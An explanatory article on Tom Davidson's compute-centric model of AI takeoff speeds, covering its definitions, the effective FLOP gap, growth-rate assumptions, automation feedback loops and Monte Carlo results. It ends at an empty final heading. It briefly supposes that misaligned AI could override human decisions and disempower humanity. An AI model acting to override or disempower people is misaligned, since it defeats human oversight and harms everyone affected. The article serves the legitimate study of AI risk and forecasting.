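# Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff speeds

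## What did Davidson ask, and how does his question differ from Christiano's?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. People who study AI risk have argued for years about how long it would take. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts says these definitions roughly match common usage. Bostrom was timing the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thought the bigger dispute was about an earlier step, from AI that already matters a great deal but falls short of people to AI that matches them.

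Davidson released a draft report on that stretch in January 2023 and the final version on 27 June 2023. The report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), puts the stretch's median length at about three years. This estimate comes from the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation that tracks AI investment, research, automation and economic output. The research group Epoch AI coded the model, ran the experiments and built a website where anyone can change the inputs (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

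In the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson lists practical reasons why the length of takeoff matters. A short takeoff leaves less time to notice clear evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. It also gives the technology less time to spread, so one company or state is more likely to gain a decisive lead.

### What the three years measure

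Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate all of them. Most of the terms in this definition have technical meanings.

A cognitive task is any part of work that the human brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. A plumber is performing cognitive tasks when he looks at a leak, chooses a plan and decides second by second what to do with the wrench, although turning the wrench is not a cognitive task. Each task is weighted by its share of everything people earned in 2020. So 20% means a fifth of the wage bill for cognitive work, which could be far more or far less than a fifth of all jobs. Davidson concedes that the list of tasks in an economy is not fixed, since new ones appear and AI will create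 some.

"Readily" sets two conditions. It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI can take over the task, and they must be able to finish within a year if they make it a priority. They need not have started. An AI that can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in an unusual format that nobody in the company produces, may fail to meet these conditions for years.

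AI can perform a task once one system does it well enough, but it can automate the task only when there is also enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email only when it could write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Davidson uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether that is one system or many narrow ones working together. If chips are scarce, AGI could therefore exist for a while before full automation is possible.

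Davidson says the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. If it were 5%, one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could mark the start of takeoff. If it were 50%, AI might already be transforming the world before takeoff officially began. The 20% mark is also easy to convert into money. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to human labour. A fifth of that half is $10 trillion, so takeoff begins when AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, assuming that firms used it wherever it was profitable. This figure is rough. Many tasks have a physical component that software cannot do, which pushes the true figure down, but AI would probably do more work than the people it replaced, which pushes it up. The estimates of the AI market that Davidson used ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and he inferred from them that AI could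 then readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

At the end of the takeoff, AI could replace all human cognitive output. Davidson thinks that AI would by then very likely be able to disempower humanity permanently if it tried.

### The starting framework: Bio Anchors

Davidson built his forecast on Bio Anchors, a long report by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. Bio Anchors forecasts when AI will become transformative by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system. It measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Cotra asked how many FLOP would have been enough to train transformative AI if algorithms had stayed at their 2020 level and a serious effort had gone on for several years. She based her estimates on comparisons with biological systems, especially the human brain, and on trends in machine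 learning. Davidson calls the equivalent quantity for AGI the AGI training requirement.

Algorithms have not stayed frozen, and a better algorithm gets more out of each operation. The framework handles this by converting everything into 2020 terms:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020

If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves what ten would have achieved in 2020, it counts as ten FLOP of effective compute. Researchers measure such quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they change so much. On this view, AGI arrives when the effective compute of the largest training run passes the training requirement. This makes the substantial assumption that bigger and better versions of current methods will produce AGI without a wholly new approach.

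A single threshold gives a date for AGI but no takeoff time. Davidson added a lower threshold, for AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. The distance between the two thresholds is the effective FLOP gap, and his best guess for it was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) of effective compute. At the growth rates in Bio Anchors, training runs would cross this gap in 11 to 15 years. Davidson gets a much shorter time because he combines Cotra's framework with what the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* calls macroeconomic models of automation. In his simulation, investment rises as AI proves useful, and AI takes over part of the research that improves it.

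### Christiano's test

The best-known definition of a slow takeoff does not involve training compute. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in a 2018 essay arguing that progress would probably be continuous. He reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so a somewhat worse AI will come before an extremely capable one. Because the worse version would still be enormously useful, the world should be changing very fast before the most powerful systems exist, and those systems would arrive in an economy that AI had already transformed.

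Christiano made this checkable by defining it in terms of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an earlier eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. The world economy has recently grown at about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth several times faster than any in living memory.

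Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, went through the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that some precursor always exists, but rejected the inference that a precursor with most of the technology would have a decent share of the impact. He argued that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. The essay had already replied that developers will optimise AI for usefulness, whereas evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for it. Yudkowsky found this reply too convenient. He expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, with no four-year doubling. Christiano is less of a gradualist than the debate makes him sound. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

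Davidson restates Christiano's test as a ratio between successive doubling times. Suppose output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1. The ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more a fast takeoff and a ratio of 2 or less a slow one, and he gives neither name to ratios in between. His version doesn't match Christiano's test exactly. Christiano would call this example slow, despite its ratio of 4, because output doubles within an eight-year period before it first doubles within two years, and within a four-year period before it first doubles within one.

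Davidson calculated the ratios for past doublings of world output from a long-run series compiled by the economist David Roodman. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since then had ratios below 2. AI Impacts found a plausible case of a ratio above 4 only around the agricultural revolution. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratios during an AI takeoff would be about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before they settled slightly below 2, and thought there was more than a 20% chance of one above 8.

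Davidson and Christiano largely agree on continuity. Davidson accepts that progress will probably be continuous but argues that it may still be very fast. Scott Alexander, reviewing the draft on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Christiano's definition also allows for fast progress, since a four-year doubling followed immediately by a one-year doubling counts as a slow takeoff, even though the two take only five years in total. Davidson adds an estimate in calendar time, which anyone planning safety work or regulation needs and which the order of two doublings does not supply.

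### The two measures on the same simulations

The simulations produce figures for both output and automation, so both measures can be applied to them. Davidson reports the median doubling time of world output at four points before AI could readily automate every cognitive task. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from those doubling times.

| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of world output | Equivalent annual growth |
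|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | about 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | about 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | about 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | about 170% |

Ten years out, the economy looks ordinary. Nine years later, it is growing at a pace that would more than double it in a year. Each doubling time reflects the pace of growth at one date. Because growth keeps speeding up, none of them is the length of a doubling that the economy actually completed, so the results of dividing each by the next (2.5, 3.5 and 3.4) are not the ratios described above.

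Suppose instead that we join the four points into a single history with a smooth curve. The first year in which output doubles then begins a little under two years before full automation. In the four years before that doubling year, output grows by roughly 75% to 90%, depending on how we draw the curve. This is just short of doubling, so the combined history narrowly counts as a fast takeoff if the four years must end before the doubling year begins.

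But that verdict is nearly worthless, because Davidson took the median separately at each date. The median at two years and the median at five years can come from different simulation runs, so the table can show a path that no simulated economy followed. Christiano's test concerns the order of events within one history, so it must be applied to each run separately.

The project's website reports such a count in its *Monte Carlo analysis*, which summarises thousands of runs with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. The probability of slow takeoff is 74%, leaving about 26% for fast, which is not far from Christiano's own one in three. The same model therefore gives a median takeoff of three years and a roughly three-quarters chance of "slow" takeoff, so whether Davidson predicts a fast or a slow takeoff depends on the measure used.

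The 74% figure is less reliable than the three-year figure. Davidson points out that the model leaves out delays in deploying AI, so its growth rates for output are probably too high. Delays that held back all AI systems equally would make growth pick up later and more gradually. But if firms adopted strong systems much faster than weak ones, output would rise more suddenly than in the simulations.

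### Capabilities and impact

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, which is how fast its actual effects on the world grow. His main measure is of capabilities takeoff, because it concerns what AI could readily automate, while Christiano's doublings measure impact takeoff.

Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to 100% in about three years. If AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, he expected deployment to take longer, around ten years to go from 20% of these tasks to more than 95%, because regulation and caution slow it down. He held this view only weakly. AI research and chip production were likely exceptions, since they face fewer rules and no wary customers. If AI is misaligned, he expected its impact to rise faster than its capabilities. Human decisions would limit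 the impact until the systems could override them, and it would then arrive almost all at once.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo objected to Christiano's definition because AI might take over before economic growth accelerates at all. Someone watching for a four-year doubling of output would then get no warning. Christiano had chosen output as an indicator of other large effects, such as military advantage, but it can't serve that purpose if it changes only after they occur. Davidson largely accepts the criticism. He calls economic measures lagging indicators and adds that physical inputs can limit output however much thinking AI does. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two, because cognitive work can't replace physical inputs such as the materials for a house.

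Davidson gave only about a 15% chance to AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI could disempower humanity, but that was enough for him to make capabilities his main measure and report output alongside. The drawback is that nobody has a straightforward way to measure what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate, whereas output appears in national accounts every quarter.

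## How does the model turn compute into a number of years?

The model calculates takeoff time by dividing the effective FLOP gap, which Davidson put at four orders of magnitude, by the rate at which effective compute in the largest training run grows. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates add. If software efficiency grows by 30% a year, FLOP per dollar by 20% and spending by 50%, effective compute grows by 100%. This is exact only for continuously compounded rates, which Davidson uses throughout. At a continuous rate of 100%, effective compute multiplies by about 2.7 in a year. Dividing a continuous rate by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) converts it into orders of magnitude, so 100% growth is a little over 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

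### Crossing the gap on investment alone

Training runs would grow even if AI did no useful work, because people would keep putting more money into chips and research. In this case, developers would build and demonstrate larger and larger systems but never deploy them.

How fast AI investment grows depends on what Davidson calls "wake-up". When he wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while he thought systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions to annual output. He expected companies and governments to notice this gap at some point and then increase investment about as fast as they could. In the Full Takeoff Model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year if 20% of tasks are worth $10 trillion. Takeoff starts at 20%, after wake-up, so investment grows at the faster rate throughout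 takeoff.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these central guesses for the period after wake-up. The last column is calculated from the growth rates.

| What grows | Continuous growth rate | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's computing used for the largest run | 75%, until it reaches a ceiling | 0.33 |
| World spending on chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | about 25% at first, then rising | 0.11 |
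| Software efficiency | 31% | 0.13 |

The total is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Once the share of computing reaches its maximum, the first row no longer contributes and the total falls to about 0.4, even though chips are improving somewhat faster by then.

In the worked example, the share can rise tenfold, which takes about three years. The largest run grows by roughly two orders of magnitude in that time. The remaining two orders of magnitude, at 0.4 a year, take nearly five more years, so the whole gap of four takes about eight years.

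The ceiling exists because a company can't use more chips than there are. Davidson thought the practical limit was about 10% of the computing the world could do in a year, which might mean using 30% of all chips for four months. In mid-2022 the largest public training run was three to four orders of magnitude below that limit. He expected the gap to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, because training runs were growing much faster than the supply of chips. After that, a developer who wants a bigger run has to wait for more chips, better chips or better algorithms.

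This matters most when the gap is small. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, a tenfold rise in the share covers half of it, and crossing it takes only two or three years. If the share had room to rise a hundredfold, one buyer could cross the whole gap at once by buying most of a year's output from a chip company such as Nvidia. Scaling up training runs early makes this less likely, because it leaves the share less room to rise by the time AI gets near the gap.

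There is little evidence for the growth rates. For chip spending, *Takeoff speeds report* looks at the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and munitions output in the Second World War. It describes its investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Davidson also set spending to speed up at wake-up, without having the simulation calculate whether the investments would be profitable.

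### What a doubling of research buys

The growth rates for hardware and software come from a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard way for economists to relate research effort to technical progress when ideas get harder to find. Each time cumulative research spending doubles, the technology doubles *r* times, where *r* measures the returns to research.

For hardware, the *Takeoff speeds report* compares spending on semiconductor research with the FLOP per dollar of GPUs, the graphics chips that developers use to train most AI. Between 2006 and 2022, FLOP per dollar grew 28% a year, while cumulative research spending grew 5.4% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 5.2, so each doubling of cumulative spending brought roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar.

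The software data are much worse. The computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition benchmark halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, an efficiency gain of 52% a year. Spending on computer vision research grew by perhaps 20% a year, estimated from a rough count of people publishing papers. These rates suggest returns of about 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who had argued that researchers get quick feedback on an established benchmark and would make slower progress on a kind of system nobody has built.

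Each doubling of hardware or software takes more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), even when the returns, *r*, are above one. The next doubling takes about 14% more research than the one before for hardware, where returns are 5.2, and 74% more for software, where returns are 1.25.

There is also a penalty for doing research in parallel. Twice as many researchers rarely make twice as much progress in a year, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The model raises each year's research input to a power, λ (lambda), before adding it to the cumulative total. Davidson's rough guess for λ was two-thirds, at which doubling the researchers yields about 1.6 times as much useful research. When research input grows steadily, the full equation is:

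growth of technology = *r* × λ × growth of research input

Past data determine only the product of *r* and λ. The estimates of 5.2 and 1.25 assume no penalty (λ = 1). With λ at two-thirds, the same data would imply returns of 7.8 and about 1.9, and the forecast for steady growth would not change. Multiplying 1.25 by two-thirds would count the penalty twice, because 1.25 is already the product of *r* and λ.

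For software, Davidson expected research input to grow at 25% a year after wake-up, and multiplying that by 1.25 gives the 31% in the table. For hardware he expected 17%, which would eventually make FLOP per dollar grow at 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. Reaching that rate would take years because hardware progress depends on cumulative research spending. If annual spending has long grown at 5%, the total already equals 20 years of spending at the current rate, so a few years of faster growth barely change it. Davidson calculated that the cumulative total would take about 8 years to reach a growth rate of even 10%, and the parallel-research penalty lengthens the delay. He thought this part of his forecast felt a little slow, since firms might double their research budgets all at once.

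### When AI does part of the work

So far people have done all the research. To let AI do some of it, the simulation uses what the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A production function is a formula that turns inputs, such as labour and machines, into output. In its simplest form, the one for software research is:

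I = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here I is the amount of research done in a year, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. With f at zero, research depends only on people. With f at one, it depends only on compute. In between, the growth rate of research is a weighted average of the other two:

growth of I = (1−f) × growth of L + f × growth of C

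Compute grows far faster than the number of researchers, so research speeds up as f, the share of tasks AI has automated, rises. If effective compute grows at about 100% a year and human effort at 25%, AI becomes the larger source of growth once it has automated roughly a quarter of the tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* also puts the threshold for hardware research at about a quarter. The threshold for the world's spending on chips is nearer 45%, because machines and buildings account for half of ordinary production and AI doesn't replace them.

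Real projects are held back by whichever part nobody can speed up. The simple formula leaves this out, so it implies that with enough compute, AI could raise research output as high as anyone liked after automating only a few tasks. The simulation therefore uses a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a parameter called ρ (rho) sets how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. At ρ = 0 it reduces to the simple formula. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest kind of work limits the total. Davidson guessed ρ = −0.5 for cognitive tasks.

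Suppose an economy consists of equally important tasks, all done by people, and AI then automates a share x of them. The people who did those tasks move to the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−x) times as much human work as before. If AI does just enough on its own tasks to keep pace, output of everything rises by that factor, which is the lower bound on the gain from automation.

For the upper bound, let the number of AIs grow without limit. Writing A for the work AI does on each automated task and H for the work people do on each of the others, the CES formula is:

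output = [x × A^ρ + (1−x) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Because ρ is negative, A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows, so the first term vanishes. Substituting 1/(1−x) for H then gives an output of (1/(1−x))^(1 − 1/ρ), which is (1/(1−x))^3 when ρ is −0.5.

| Share of tasks automated | Lower bound, 1/(1−x) | Upper bound, 1/(1−x)^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | about 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

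Automating half the tasks can't raise output more than eightfold, however many AIs are running, because people still have to do the other half. This limit rises steeply as the human share shrinks. The same limits apply to research, where they cap the immediate increase in how much gets done each year. The rate of progress then falls somewhat as the easier ideas run out.

Even at full automation, physical capital limits progress. Davidson assigns a fixed share of tasks to machines and equipment, and neither people nor AI can do them. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra capital would raise world output only about sixfold, and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computers that run experiments play the role of physical capital. A million AI researchers may think of new training methods very quickly, but they still need chips to test them.

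### One step of the simulation

The simulation moves forward in time steps and repeats the same sequence in each.

1. It multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the size of the largest training run.
2. It converts that size into a share of tasks AI can perform. In the best-guess case, 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them, with a formula filling in the levels between. Research tasks need slightly less, so AI might already do 40% of research when it can do 20% of the wider economy.
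3. It checks whether there is enough computing power to run AI on those tasks in place of the people doing them.
4. It spreads people over the tasks that remain and works out how much research and how much ordinary output the world produces.
5. It adds the new research to the running totals, which improves software and hardware, and uses the new output to update spending on chips. If automation lifts world growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster.

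The next step then begins with a larger training run.

The third stage rarely causes a delay. Suppose a developer trains AGI with 10³⁶ effective FLOP over about four months, or ten million seconds. The chips must then perform 10²⁹ effective FLOP per second. If one AGI needs 10¹⁶ per second to run, the same chips could run ten trillion copies after training, which matches the number Davidson gives. He also considered using this surplus compute earlier, by letting a weaker system think for longer or write many answers and pick the best. He thought this might reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude.

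More effective compute speeds up research in two ways. Larger training runs let AI take over new tasks, and a larger supply of computing lets more copies of the AI work on tasks it can already do. The extra research then produces still more effective compute. AI also raises world output, which increases spending on chips and so adds to effective compute.

Software has the quickest feedback because a better algorithm can run on every existing chip immediately. Factories have to manufacture a better chip before anyone can use it, and each year's production only adds to the chips already installed.

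If AI did all the software research, this feedback could keep accelerating without any new chips. Suppose the AI researchers double the total amount of research ever done. Doubling it again will take twice as much work, but software has now doubled *r* times, so the same chips can run correspondingly more researchers. If *r* is above one, the workforce has more than doubled and the second doubling takes less time than the first; if *r* is below one, it takes longer. With a parallel-research penalty, acceleration instead requires *r* × λ to exceed one. Davidson's value of 1.25 is only just high enough for acceleration, and he expected returns to fall as algorithms approached their limits. He still thought acceleration more likely than not, though he warned that slow or expensive experiments could prevent it.

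### From 8 years to 12, and then to 5

Davidson says that with automation switched off, the Full Takeoff Model takes about 12 years to cross the same gap of four orders of magnitude, compared with 8 in the simple calculation. The simulation includes delays that the simple version leaves out or treats loosely, including the parallel-research penalty and the time new chips take to make up much of the world's stock. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* lists 14 years for what looks like the same case, so the 12 is approximate.

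Including automation in the model cuts the time to about 5 years. The average speed rises from about a third of an order of magnitude a year to 0.8, but very unevenly. At the beginning of takeoff, AI does a minority of the research, and rising human investment still accounts for much of the growth. Near the end, software and hardware each double in months.

Davidson says automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster on average, but the effect varies considerably between cases. In the appendix, automation shortens takeoff from 46.5 years to 27 under his conservative inputs, a factor of 1.7, and from 16.5 years to 3.7 in a best-guess case where AGI takes less compute to train, a factor of about 4.5. The 5-year figure uses a single best guess for every input, whereas the 3-year median comes from the Monte Carlo runs.

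## Which inputs produce the three-year median?

The AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap affect the model's takeoff time more than any other inputs. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes both as very important and very uncertain. The median takeoff is three years, shorter than the five years that Davidson's best guesses give, partly because a low training requirement rules out a large gap.

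### The compute needed for AGI

Davidson took the training compute requirement from Cotra's Bio Anchors report and made two changes. Cotra's median of 10³⁵ FLOP was for training transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Davidson thought AGI would be harder to build, so he raised the median tenfold, to 10³⁶ FLOP. He also cut the probability that training would take more compute than evolution did from 10% to 4%.

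The largest training run at the time, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson's median estimate for AGI was about 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. The gap between the 20% threshold and AGI had to be smaller than this, because the systems of 2022 plainly could not do 20% of cognitive tasks.

Davidson doubted that 300 times more compute would be enough to automate 20% of tasks, which left at most nine orders of magnitude for the gap. Rough market data in the *Takeoff speeds report* suggest a tighter limit. The value AI added to the economy was doubling about every two years, while training runs grew about tenfold over the same period. Even if AI could already automate 1% of tasks, it would need more than four doublings to reach 20%. Those doublings would take more than four orders of magnitude of compute, leaving less than 7.5 for the gap.

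### The evidence about the gap

Davidson explains the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured AI as a tide rising over a landscape of human skills. The height of the land represents how hard a task is for AI, and its area represents how much people earn by doing that task. The gap is how far the water has to rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering the highest peak.

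Some of the evidence comes from Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of how larger GPT language models would perform on a set of benchmarks. He projected that models would need four or five orders of magnitude more training compute to pass 90% on the hardest benchmark than on the easiest. Davidson dropped a text-completion test that was too close to what the models train on, which brought the figure to four. He subtracted one because researchers had since found more efficient ways to scale models. He then added two, for a total of five, because researchers tend to pick benchmarks of about the right difficulty for current models, and paid work is far more varied. The two he added are a guess about how much more varied it is.

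Davidson got a similar number from the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 used about 300 times more effective compute, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. His rough sense was that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need about two more improvements of that size to do all of them, which again makes five orders of magnitude. The numbers for games are much smaller. Going from just below professional level at Go to the best in the world takes only 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, but Go is a single game, and he treated this as an underestimate.

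Evidence from brain size also suggests a smaller gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points. He thought a rise in IQ from 45 to 155 would be enough to go from doing less than 20% of cognitive tasks to practically all of them. If AI models gain from size as brains do, a model ten times larger would make the same improvement. Larger models also need more training data, so training compute would rise a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude.

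The estimate could easily be lower. People with bigger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, and without the extra data the estimate drops to one order of magnitude. Starting at an IQ of 70 and ending at 125 halves it again. But AI's abilities are much less even than a person's, just as a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply in their head. The comparison with brains leaves out this unevenness, which is a large part of what the gap is supposed to measure.

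Training on long tasks could make the gap larger. Bio Anchors defines "horizon length" as how long a model has to work on each example before anyone can tell whether it is improving. Suppose ten-second examples are enough to train AI for 20% of tasks, but the rest require month-long examples. Each month-long example takes over 100,000 times more compute than a ten-second one, so the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude. Because researchers dispute whether horizon length is a useful concept, Davidson gave this argument little weight unless training AGI turns out to require a very large amount of compute.

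The gap is smaller if it is hard to automate only part of a job. Suppose all jobs draw on the same 100 small tasks and each job needs 90 of them. If AI is practical for firms to use only once it can do 80 of a job's 90 tasks, they will automate very little for a long time. Then AI will become useful in most jobs at about the same time, shortly before it can do them completely. In that case, AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks is already close to AGI.

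The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between domains, including benchmarks | About 5, and more than 3 | 4 |
| Progress within a domain, including GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5, and more than 4 | 3 |
| Brain size across animal species | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | About 2 to 3 | 3 |
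| Training on long tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Davidson estimated a gap of four orders of magnitude and said that anything from one to eight was plausible. He would guess a smaller gap, two to three orders of magnitude, if training AGI took only 10³⁰ FLOP, and a larger one, five to six, if it took 10³⁸ or more.

### Averaging lower bounds

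A reviewer of the draft thought Davidson had combined this evidence incorrectly. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer defines the gap as the distance between the easiest economically useful task for an AI and the hardest. Evidence from brain size can give only a minimum for this distance, because it tracks how demanding tasks are for people, and tasks that are equally demanding for people can differ enormously in how hard they are for machines. If one method shows that the gap is at least two and another shows that it is at least five, then the gap is at least five, and it makes no sense to average the two numbers to get 3.5.

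The reviewer also rejected the evidence from progress within a single domain. AI passed the whole human range in some domains before it entered the range in others, so the width of one range is weak evidence of the distance between domains. That width could even exaggerate the gap. Only the very best Go players make a living from the game, so most of the range of human skill at Go has no economic value.

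The argument about lower bounds is sound, and it applies to both the draft and the final report. The published table marks some of the estimates as minimums, but the overall figure of four is still below the five that Davidson drew from AI systems themselves. The best reason for going below five is that jobs are hard to partly automate. This is direct evidence about the gap, and it isn't a lower bound. How much it should lower the figure is a matter of judgement.

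The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* divides a median gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude by a speed of 1.3 a year to get about three years. At the same speed, a gap of five would take a little under four years and a gap of eight about six, so correcting the gap alone would lengthen the forecast, but not to decades. The deck's conservative case takes 16 years because it combines a gap of eight with a speed of only 0.5 a year.

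The reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than Davidson predicted if a model like his was right, but saw a good chance that new algorithmic tricks would make it much faster. Overall, the reviewer did not expect a slow takeoff.

### Ten thousand runs

Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different values. For nearly every input, Davidson supplied a best guess, an "aggressive" value that makes takeoff faster and a "conservative" value that makes it slower. Half the draws fall on each side of the best guess, and all fall between the aggressive and conservative values. Within each half, draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. The exception is the training requirement, which is drawn from the adjusted Bio Anchors distribution.

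The draws are also correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on chips and hardware research usually does too. A high training requirement tends to go with a large gap, since both would follow if AGI needed training on long tasks. A low requirement tends to go with fast growth in investment, because investment would start from a lower base. In the notes published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson says he probably made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extreme results. Keeping every draw inside its range has the opposite effect.

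Some combinations of inputs imply that AI already had abilities it clearly lacked. Suppose a run draws a training requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude. AI would then reach the 20% threshold at 10²³ FLOP, less than PaLM had used, so it should have been able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks by 2022. Whenever a draw implies that AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, the program keeps the training requirement and redraws the other inputs. Davidson exempted the requirement because Bio Anchors had already accounted for AGI not seeming close, and he didn't want to count that evidence twice.

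Redrawing removes many of the large gaps and lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which shortens the median takeoff from five years to about four. The further drop to 2.9 years comes from runs in which research is much easier to automate than the wider economy. In those runs, AI is already doing most of the research when takeoff begins, so progress is fast from the start.

The rule resolves every conflict in favour of the Bio Anchors requirement. Someone who trusted the evidence for a large gap more than Cotra's estimates could instead keep the gap and conclude that AGI needs more compute. Davidson includes this argument in his best case for a slow takeoff. He adds that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, which should make people wary of a model in which it crosses the range for most paid work in under ten years. He thought slower growth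 in investment might partly explain the difference, as might the much narrower range among professionals than among all players.

A tenth of takeoffs last less than 0.8 years and a tenth last more than 12.5. *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a mean of 5.1 years, well above the median, because a minority of runs are very slow. These figures leave out the 11% of runs in which AI still can't automate everything by 2100. AGI is probably hard to train in those runs, so including them would make the typical takeoff somewhat longer.

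Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, and a median AGI date of 2045 instead of 2043. These figures apparently come from another version of the model or its inputs. The published report also gives inconsistent values for wake-up, 6% of tasks in the main text and 3% in a footnote.

### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

Davidson knew many people would find a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP too high, so he reported a second set of runs with a median of about 10³¹. The comparison below gives takeoff times in years and the dates when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

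| Percentile | Takeoff, median 10³⁶ | Takeoff, median 10³¹ | Date, median 10³⁶ | Date, median 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

Cutting the compute needed to train AGI by a factor of 100,000 brings the median date forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff by 1.2 years, or about 40%.

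Takeoff gets shorter partly because an AGI requirement of 10³¹ FLOP limits the gap between the 20% threshold and AGI. That requirement is only 6.5 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2022. If the 20% threshold is above 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap must be less than four orders of magnitude.

When AGI takes little compute to train, developers also cross the gap faster, because they reach the 20% threshold while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. That leaves more room to increase the share. In the simulations, most takeoffs of under a year combine a small gap with plenty of room to increase this share.

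Davidson concludes that a takeoff lasting decades is plausible only if AGI is very hard to train. If weaker systems were as valuable as he expected, training runs would become large enough for AGI within about ten years, unless AGI required an extremely large amount of compute.

### Which inputs matter most

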